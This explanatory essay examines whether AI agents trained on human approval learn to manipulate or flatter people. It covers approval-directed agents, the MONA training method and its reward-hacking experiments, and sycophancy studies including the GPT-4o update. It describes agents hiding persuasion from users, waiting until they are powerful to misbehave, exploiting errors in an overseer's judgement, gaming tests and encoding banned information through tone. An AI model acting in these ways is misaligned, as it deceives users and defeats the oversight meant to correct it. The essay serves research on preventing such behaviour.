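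The agent can choose who rates it or change which people exist to rate it. An assistant might ask for a rating from the excited café owner rather than her husband. A more powerful agent could change the population. Suppose it maximises the average score of three people, who give it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.63. If the third person died and dropped out of the calculation, the average would rise to 0.9. If the agent instead created seven people who were delighted by everything and gave it 1, the average of all ten would be 0.89.

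Hibbard blocks both moves by fixing the list of people in advance and giving anyone who dies a score of 0. The death would then lower the average to 0.6, and the newcomers' scores would not count. He would let the people already on the list decide by consensus who should join it later.

Even with a fixed list, an agent can please a majority at a minority's expense. It would choose scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 over 0.6 from everybody, because the average is slightly higher. Under a rule that maximised the lowest score, which Hibbard takes from the philosopher John Rawls, it would choose the equal scores, but then a single inconsolable person would determine everything the agent did. Hibbard prefers a compromise in which improvements to low scores count for more. One way to do this is to average the square roots of the scores, which gives 0.74 for the unequal scores and 0.77 for the equal ones,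 though this protects the minority only if the agent has to ask them.

### Don't people disapprove of manipulation?

People who discover that an agent has manipulated them usually resent it, so manipulation can lose approval as well as win it. Suppose a unit of persuasion wins 3 units of approval if the user doesn't notice it and loses 5 if she does. If she notices a fraction q of the time, the assistant can expect 3 − 8q units of approval from each unit of persuasion. Useful work is better than persuasion when she notices more than 25% of the time. If she notices between 25% and 37.5% of the time, the assistant does all the useful work, then puts its spare effort into persuasion.

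A more skilful assistant can change this balance. If undetected persuasion won 9 units instead of 3, she would have to notice it 57% of the time to make work the better choice. The threat of detection also gives the assistant more reason to hide its persuasion. At a detection rate of 40%, persuasion loses 0.2 units on average, but if the assistant can halve that rate, persuasion gains 1.4 units on average, more than work does.

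People also have to keep disapproving after they find out, which Bob does not do. Their disapproval has to matter to the agent for as long as it operates. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post argued that a weak AI that looked far enough ahead would care little about its programmers' few smiles. It would behave well mainly to gain their trust, because it could produce vastly more smiles once it was powerful. Punishing such an AI whenever people caught it misbehaving would teach it to wait until it was powerful.

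### Won't rivals and critics expose it?

A competitor, a journalist or the user's accountant may notice what the user has missed. These critics can expose the manipulation if they can see what the agent did, can reach the people it has misled, and are believed. Dependence on the agent undermines the last two conditions. Hibbard expected the value of a network to grow with the square of the number of its users, so that one or a few machines would eventually be in constant contact with everybody. Critics would then have to reach the public through the machine they were criticising.

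Competition may also favour an agent that persuades over one that helps. If p is 1.5, an assistant that only persuades gets 15 units of approval, whereas one that does the useful work and never persuades gets 6. Users who choose the assistant they like best will choose the first. A rival can win them back by exposing it, but only if they are more grateful for the warning than annoyed by it, and a rival that also maximises approval might do better by flattering them too. Critics, like auditors, are more useful if their income doesn't depend on pleasing the people they warn.

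### Do real agents maximise anything?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defended Hibbard by arguing that these scenarios assume an implausible kind of mind, one that reasons from a rigid goal and treats its conclusions as infallible even while its programmers protest. He argues that any truly intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and would take the protests as evidence that it had. He expects intelligent machines to work more like people, who balance many weak constraints at once, so that no single goal can override the others. He cites the roughly seven billion people alive as working examples of this kind of mind, and says there are none of the rigid kind.

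Yudkowsky considered having a machine check its plans with its programmers, but warned that if its goal was to maximise their satisfaction, it might achieve this better by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with them first would rewire them before asking. This is a good reply if their approval is permission the machine needs before it acts, but it fails if their approval is a score to be raised, because a machine that rewires them and then asks will get the highest score.

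The seven billion human examples also include con artists and flatterers, so an agent can manipulate people without maximising anything. It may do so just to save effort. Suppose the café assistant is content with 6 units of approval and tries to get them with as little effort as possible. If a unit of work earns 1 unit of approval and a unit of persuasion earns 1.5 (p = 1.5), it can do 6 units of work or 4 units of persuasion, and it will choose persuasion. An agent with limited ambitions would manipulate people less than a maximiser would, but it would need some other reason to prefer honest work.

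Training can also lead an agent to maximise approval without ever calculating how to win it. When p is above 1, an assistant that happens to persuade slightly more will score slightly higher, and training on that score will strengthen the habit. Loosemore's reply holds only if an agent's other constraints survive this training as well as guide its reasoning.

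## Is it safer to seek approval of each action than approval of the results?

Loosemore imagined a machine that treats its programmers' approval as permission to act rather than as a score to raise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed something similar in December 2014. His agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

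Suppose the café owner is the overseer, and Arthur is deciding whether to leave the wages out of its reply to her. She would enjoy a reply without them tonight, but if she spent an afternoon considering whether Arthur should leave them out, she would say no, so Arthur mentions them. Arthur also has no reason to make her easier to please next month, because it is not trying to raise next month's ratings.

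### What Christiano hoped to gain

A designer who gives a powerful agent a goal has to correctly describe good outcomes, perhaps ones far in the future. Hugh has an easier job, since he judges only the next action. If something unexpected happens, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of in the new situation.

Christiano also expected milder failures. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do sloppy work, but it won't pursue a mistaken goal with all its skill. It also won't hide its mistakes unless Hugh's ratings happen to favour hiding them. Arthur can manage with a rough understanding of Hugh, since even a crude model of people predicts that they would disapprove of an agent that killed or deceived them.

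Mistakes in the design should also be easier to correct. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist repair, because the repaired version would pursue something else. Arthur would accept a repair, or even a new overseer, if Hugh approved. One risk is that someone could talk Hugh into handing over his role as overseer.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both it and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the results. If Arthur finds a winning chess sacrifice that Hugh would still consider a blunder after long thought, it will play a move Hugh likes better. Christiano proposes starting with modest agents and making Hugh more capable as Arthur improves, for instance by giving him AI assistants. He also worried that very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities, so he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

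### Rating a risky crossing

Hugh might give the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show why this is dangerous. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if Arthur drives across, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh will give crossing a 1 if the bridge is sound, and the detour a 1 if it isn't. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, and drives across.

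These ratings make a needless detour as bad as a bridge collapse. Hugh can fix this by making the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. For example, if the detour adds only a few minutes, he could rate it 0.999 whatever the state of the bridge.

| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge holds | Rating if it collapses | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
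| Best action only | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By what is at stake | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By what is at stake | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Arthur now takes the detour. Hugh could also judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and give a low rating to crossing without checking, even if the bridge would have held. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if Hugh understands Arthur's reasoning.

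Chatbot ratings that record only which of two answers is better have the same fault, because they don't show whether the rejected answer was slightly worse or disastrous.

### Asking people before changing them

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared Christiano's idea with an older remedy for wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) sets out his argument. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposed way of building such agents.)

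Demski's "easy problem of wireheading" arises when an agent tries to maximise the number its utility function produces. Suppose the function counts the loan applications an assistant completes correctly. The assistant could edit the function so that it always produces a million. Having the assistant score each plan with its current function solves this problem. Editing the function completes no applications, so that plan scores 0.

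In the hard problem, a person gives the score, and the agent can raise it by deceiving or changing her. Christiano's proposal applies the same remedy. The agent judges each plan by what the person would think of it now, before the agent has influenced her. The café owner might be delighted with an assistant that had flattered her for a month until she stopped seeing her accountant, but she would reject this plan if the assistant described it to her today.

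As with Hibbard's remedy, judging plans by people's present values can lock in bad values. Arthur avoids this only if Hugh would change his mind on reflection and Arthur can predict this.

### Errors in the predicted Hugh

Hugh could not inspect every plan himself. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* points out that one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful AI work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Arthur therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which will sometimes be wrong about what Hugh would approve of.

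Alex Turner, who writes about how AI systems form goals, argues that an agent aiming for the highest predicted rating will search for these errors. He imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy do their homework. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher, though, so she overrates time spent near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about her evaluations works this out and spends less time on his work and more near the gym, while the boy who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit her error.

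In Turner's objection, the boy consults his own model of his mother and chooses the plan that scores highest under it. He doesn't have to do anything to her, or even show her his plans. Judging plans by the present Hugh's approval therefore removes Arthur's reason to alter Hugh, but Arthur may still choose an action because its description would confuse Hugh.

This problem gets worse as the agent considers more options. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful but gets top marks from the predicted Hugh. If Arthur considers 10 actions at random, it has about a 1% chance of coming across at least one of these. With 1,000 actions the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. Turner accepts that the problem varies in severity, since a person choosing between three research projects rarely makes a fatal mistake this way. He worries most about a powerful agent searching a huge range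 of plans.

Improving Hugh helps if judging a plan is easier than inventing one, as it often is. Turner doubts that judging is still easier when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs plans to fool him. For example, an auditor may find it easy to check honest accounts but very hard to check accounts that an equally clever fraudster prepared for her.

Hugh may also fail to understand an honest plan. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes a hypothetical AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no useful opinion about this, so a substitute that accurately predicts his opinion won't have one either. Arthur could explain the idea in terms that Hugh knows, but Hugh would then be judging the explanation, and Arthur's choice of what to explain would affect the rating.

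The post still supports pursuing the proposal, partly because people who take pride in their honesty won't trick someone they admire into praising it. But it offers no finished design for an AI that would behave this way.

### Can Hugh approve the reasoning too?

Christiano anticipated that an agent might exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, so he proposed extending approval to Arthur's internal decisions. Arthur would make a calculation because Hugh would approve of making it, not because it might lead to a highly rated action. To exploit Hugh's errors, Arthur would first have to decide to look for them, and Hugh would disapprove of that decision.

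This would rule out a deliberate search for Hugh's weak points, if Arthur recognises such a search. It doesn't remove the errors, because Arthur still has to predict what Hugh would think of each step. If Arthur builds a plan in 100 steps and chooses each from 10 options, it compares 1,000 options. If the predicted Hugh misjudges one option in a thousand, Arthur has a 63% chance of meeting at least one misjudged option. But the mistake now affects only one step, and Hugh's judgement of the later steps may correct it.

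The agent also has to run some calculations without Hugh's approval, because predicting whether he would approve of a calculation itself takes calculations. Christiano compares these to the low-level instructions in any program, which a computer carries out without reference to a goal. The comparison is reasonable for moving a number from one part of memory to another, but it is harder to apply to a large neural network, whose work is not divided into steps that a person could read and rate.

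Christiano at first thought that designers probably could not get an approval-directed agent if they searched for programs that behave well but had no control over the programs' internal workings. He later decided that they probably could, even with standard methods for training neural networks.

### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned part of the idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They divide a task into steps, such as single replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow it. MONA strengthens it according to only

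rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. Training is short-sighted, and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose the café assistant acts in two steps. First, it either checks the owner's figures or persuades her to stop seeing her accountant. Then it praises her plan, and the praise pleases her more if no accountant has criticised the plan.

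| First step | Approval of first step | Approval of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check her figures | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Persuade her to stop seeing her accountant | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours getting rid of the accountant, because 13 is more than 9. MONA compares only 5 with 3, so it favours checking the figures. It also would not reward an assistant for turning Carroll and colleagues' Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the first step scores −100.

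Farquhar and colleagues call the accountant strategy multi-step reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unwanted way that takes at least two steps. They prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step. If the café owner would give 6 for the suggestion that she save money on her accountant, MONA would reward that suggestion after all.

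### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback in all three tests, so any difference between the two came from how each used the feedback in training.

The first experiment was a programming task for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, models trained the ordinary way wrote the same trivial test ten times. One of them, asked for code to sort a list, tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher rewards, but MONA's code did better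 on a separate set of good tests.

MONA's success here may depend partly on the scorer. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, Filan points out that trivial tests are also correct, so MONA may not discourage them. Lindner replies that MONA gives the model no extra incentive to write them, and that the scorer probably rated thorough tests higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try a scorer that judged correctness alone.

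In the second test, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Models trained the ordinary way scored higher than this without mentioning nationality.

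These models had learned to convey nationality through tone. One summary said that a Welsh teacher with $355 left over each year had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary said she had very little disposable income. Swapping the nationality labels greatly reduced these models' scores, which confirms that they were using nationality. It made no difference to the MONA models, which scored about 0.4.

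The penalty may not have taught the ordinary models to hide what they were doing. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the models still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

In the third test, a simple agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the DeepMind team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

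These MONA agents had an ideal overseer, since the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. In another experiment, MONA trained an agent that always cheated to stop, showing that MONA can do more than keep an agent from discovering the cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA with two agents bidding against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents never settled into this. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

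### What if the overseer looks at results?

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan test, but calculated approval for each summary by having a fixed copy of the model use it to decide the loan, then scoring that decision. The model being trained soon learned which tone would lead the copy to the profitable answer, so nationality again affected the decisions. Each summary was still trained as a single step, but its approval now depended on a result.

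An overseer can also let results influence approval in less obvious ways, for example by asking a prediction market which summaries will lead to high scores. Some traders may notice that a summary's tone gives away nationality and bet on that basis without telling the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect that overseers will often do better to judge how useful the step looks if the agent continues the task, because they can then approve plans that they recognise as good but could not carry out. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and passes the reward back to each step has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

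Simulated hindsight improved advice in *RLHS*, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such feedback can reward an agent for arranging a good-looking outcome over several steps. Approval of results is better at exposing bad advice when its effects will be obvious, but approval of actions is safer when the agent can influence how the results look.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that even when a person is asked to approve only an action, the results they imagine can affect their approval. In Filan's version of his example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a scheming agent could do well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps of a scheme usually look odd and earn less approval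 than honest work.

Filan and Lindner agreed that overseers are most at risk when they can foresee that a scheme will get a high score but not how. An overseer who can't foresee the high score has no reason to reward the scheme, and one who can foresee how the agent will get it will object. Lindner thought the dangerous case would be rare for a person thinking a plan through, but accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan suggested that it could also happen when an agent hands work to a company or another program, since the overseer may know what the helper will achieve but not how.

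### What short-sighted training gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, because MONA does not maximise total reward. This is no loss when the measure is poor, as in the programming test, but otherwise the agent may miss excellent plans that the overseer can't appreciate.

Farquhar and colleagues show that the loss depends on the overseer. If approval matches how much reward an ideal agent could still earn after each step, MONA finds the best possible policy. If it matches how much a human expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's choice at each step, as long as it leaves a position the expert could use.

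Their example of what MONA would probably miss is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought it a poor example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program to improve a great deal, since he often recognises a good research proposal he would not have thought of himself.

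Designers can trade some safety for performance by using longer steps or by letting training look a few steps ahead. In the camera test, agents that looked further ahead were more likely to finish the task and to cheat. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do well. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For a research task that takes a day, this might mean judging the agent's approach after an hour.

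The method relies on errors within a step being less serious than schemes that span several. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, expect most single-step errors to produce useless rather than dangerous behaviour. A reply to their post describes an agent that is booking a restaurant table when its overseer carelessly approves of clicking "Menu". The agent can then go back and click "Book", so the mistake wastes a few seconds. A single step could do far more damage if it sent money or deleted a backup.

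The researchers designed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Replacing the ideal overseer

A real overseer will be less reliable than the one in the camera test. Heath replaced that overseer with two small programs that learned from examples. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the cheat. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

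This result does not show that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance of discovering how to push in two. With more training, it might learn the task, the cheat or both. Heath also notes that the programs may have given too weak a signal to teach the agent anything.

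Lindner wanted tests in more realistic settings, where developers try to build the best agent they can and must choose what kind of approval to use. He pointed out that ordinary training on human ratings is already close to MONA, because developers usually train a chatbot on the rating of a single response. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single response, so MONA offers no protection against flattery.

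## Does training on human ratings produce flattery, and does flattery harm users?

Whether a chatbot learns to flatter from people's ratings depends on what the raters reward and how the model behaved before anyone rated it.

### From comparisons to habits

A developer usually builds a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, a program learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers written by people or existing models. In preference training, the developer trains a reward model on human raters' choices.

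The reward model gives each answer a score, r. During its training, the developer adjusts it until the scores fit the raters' choices under the formula

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, to discourage nonsense that happens to score well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which in theory leads to the same result.

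A slight preference among raters can change the model's behaviour a lot. Suppose raters choose praise for the café plan over an equally well-written warning 55% of the time. The formula then scores praise 0.2 points higher. In theory, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts by praising such plans half the time, it ends up praising them 88% of the time if β is 0.1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.05.

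### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They studied comparisons that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about the same accuracy as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

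But users are often right, and then an answer that matches their beliefs isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of comparisons, including Anthropic's, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject, the user's openness and how the ratings were collected. Raters might therefore favour praise for business plans but corrections for tax returns, and a model could learn to flatter users only about their business plans.

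### Flattery before the ratings

Researchers long assumed that preference training was the main cause of sycophancy, but they rarely tested models from before that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned correct answers when challenged. Another measured how far it protected the user's self-image. In a third, a user described their background and opinions and then asked which of two positions the model supported, and the table shows how often the models took the user's side.

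| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. OLMo's largest reported increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. For each model, the four datasets that activated this pattern most strongly were all fine-tuning datasets. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour.

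*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt. Base models rarely dropped their answers when the user objected, but every model with later training did. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Some of those changes may not have been deference, since base models are poor at conversation and might have changed their answers anyway. Both studies found that models already give way to users after fine-tuning, before preference training begins.

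Ratings could still be an indirect cause of flattery. If a developer fine-tunes a new model on answers from an older chatbot that learned from ratings, the new model may copy the chatbot's flattery. Small research models also don't show what happens when a company trains on live reactions from hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI did train on such reactions in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed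 on 2 May.

In training, OpenAI scores each answer on several weighted signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

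For example, suppose a frank reply scores 1 point above praise on the main signal but 2 points below it on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings get a fifth of the total weight, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if they get two-fifths, praise scores 0.2 points higher.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

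By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users' reactions were positive. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, invite volunteers to try new versions early, and offer users a choice of personalities.

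The episode is good evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a widely used model more flattering. It is weaker evidence about how much of the change those ratings caused, because OpenAI altered several things at once and neither account includes a test of the ratings alone.

### Siding with the user

Someone who asks for personal advice often states no fact that a model could get wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, therefore measures social sycophancy, which means protecting too much of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image people want others to have of them. In the first version of the benchmark, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, far more often than people did.

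The current version scores four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or conduct, softening guidance until it is indirect, accepting the user's account of a situation without question, and moral sycophancy. The last is the easiest to recognise as a fault. Researchers describe a dispute to the model from one side, then from the other side in a separate conversation, and the model contradicts itself if it tells both people they did nothing wrong.

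In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 AI models and human advisers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They excluded replies that took no clear position. Four of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven were published for anyone to run.

On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, apparently in percentage points, since the study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer at fault in every selected post, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements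 about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The Decoder describes a milder case from the study. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

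### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, again with the forum's verdict against them. Each participant, unaware of the verdict, read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on seven-point scales. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

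The table shows how many points the flattering advice added or subtracted, compared with the critical advice.

| Measure | First imagined quarrel (804 people) | Second imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
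| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. Even so, flattery increased their belief that they were in the right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10%. They also had more trust in the flattering chatbot's competence and integrity.

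One reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment those who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

### Why satisfaction doesn't reveal the harm

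If a developer had run the third experiment as a product test and recorded only what users thought of the two chatbots, the flattering one would have scored higher on quality, trust and the wish to return, and the developer would have released it. OpenAI relied on a similar test in April 2025. Recruiting more users wouldn't have helped, because a larger sample only measures the same preference more precisely. Users also give higher ratings to better advice, so a developer can't tell from a rise in ratings whether the advice got better or more flattering.

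Waiting before asking for a rating may not help either. The café owner will eventually find out about the wages, but a man who never apologised to his friend will not find out how the friend would have responded, and nobody asks the friend for a rating.

The flattery would have harmed people only if they should have made amends. The forum had judged them at fault in the imagined quarrels, but in the real ones some participants may have been right to stand firm, and the critical chatbot's replies may have led them to apologise needlessly. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral adviser for comparison, because they found people often took neutral replies as approval. Their experiments show that flattery and criticism lead people to different conclusions, but not whether a flattered person ends up worse off than someone who asked nobody for advice.

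### Flattering advice or no advice?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include decisions made without advice. Each of about 1,500 participants made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or what tax somebody owed. Most decisions affected real payments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes before some decisions, to one instructed to be more flattering before others, and to nobody before the rest.

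The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it did not widen it compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

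Their explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. A person inclined to give the stranger nothing may hear three arguments for keeping the money and two for sharing it, one of which is new to her. If she expects a chatbot to take her side, she can also discount its support, much as onlookers discount the generosity of a paid blood donor. Participants who used AI less than once a week moved less towards the other side, perhaps because they had not yet learned to discount flattery.

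This doesn't contradict the results on personal quarrels, because people have more of their self-image at stake in a quarrel than in an estimate of somebody's tax. The café plan resembles both cases. Its costs can be calculated, so an agreeable assistant might still mention the wages, and the owner could then judge their importance for herself. But she is also attached to the plan, and if the assistant leaves out the wages to please her, she can't learn about them by discounting its praise.

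Conlon and Schwardmann also found a limit to how much flattery people want. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred endorsement, but the alternative was disapproval. Both results are consistent with people liking an adviser who takes their side but finding one who overdoes it tiresome. If so, a company that followed its users' ratings would stop short of extreme flattery, though it might still settle on more than is good for them.

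### Is warmth the problem?

Kindness is often valuable in itself. Someone whose mother has just died may need comfort more than a critique of how they are handling the funeral. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) notes that even *ELEPHANT* considers validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's account appropriate in some contexts. A high score on these measures therefore indicates sycophancy mainly when the user is in the wrong.

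In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately from content by making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. An assistant could therefore tell a user it understands why she was hurt, and then tell her she should apologise. But developers may find this combination hard to train. Klem and Peters cite evidence that making a model's conversation warmer can also make it more sycophantic.

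### Intentions, and effects that may fade

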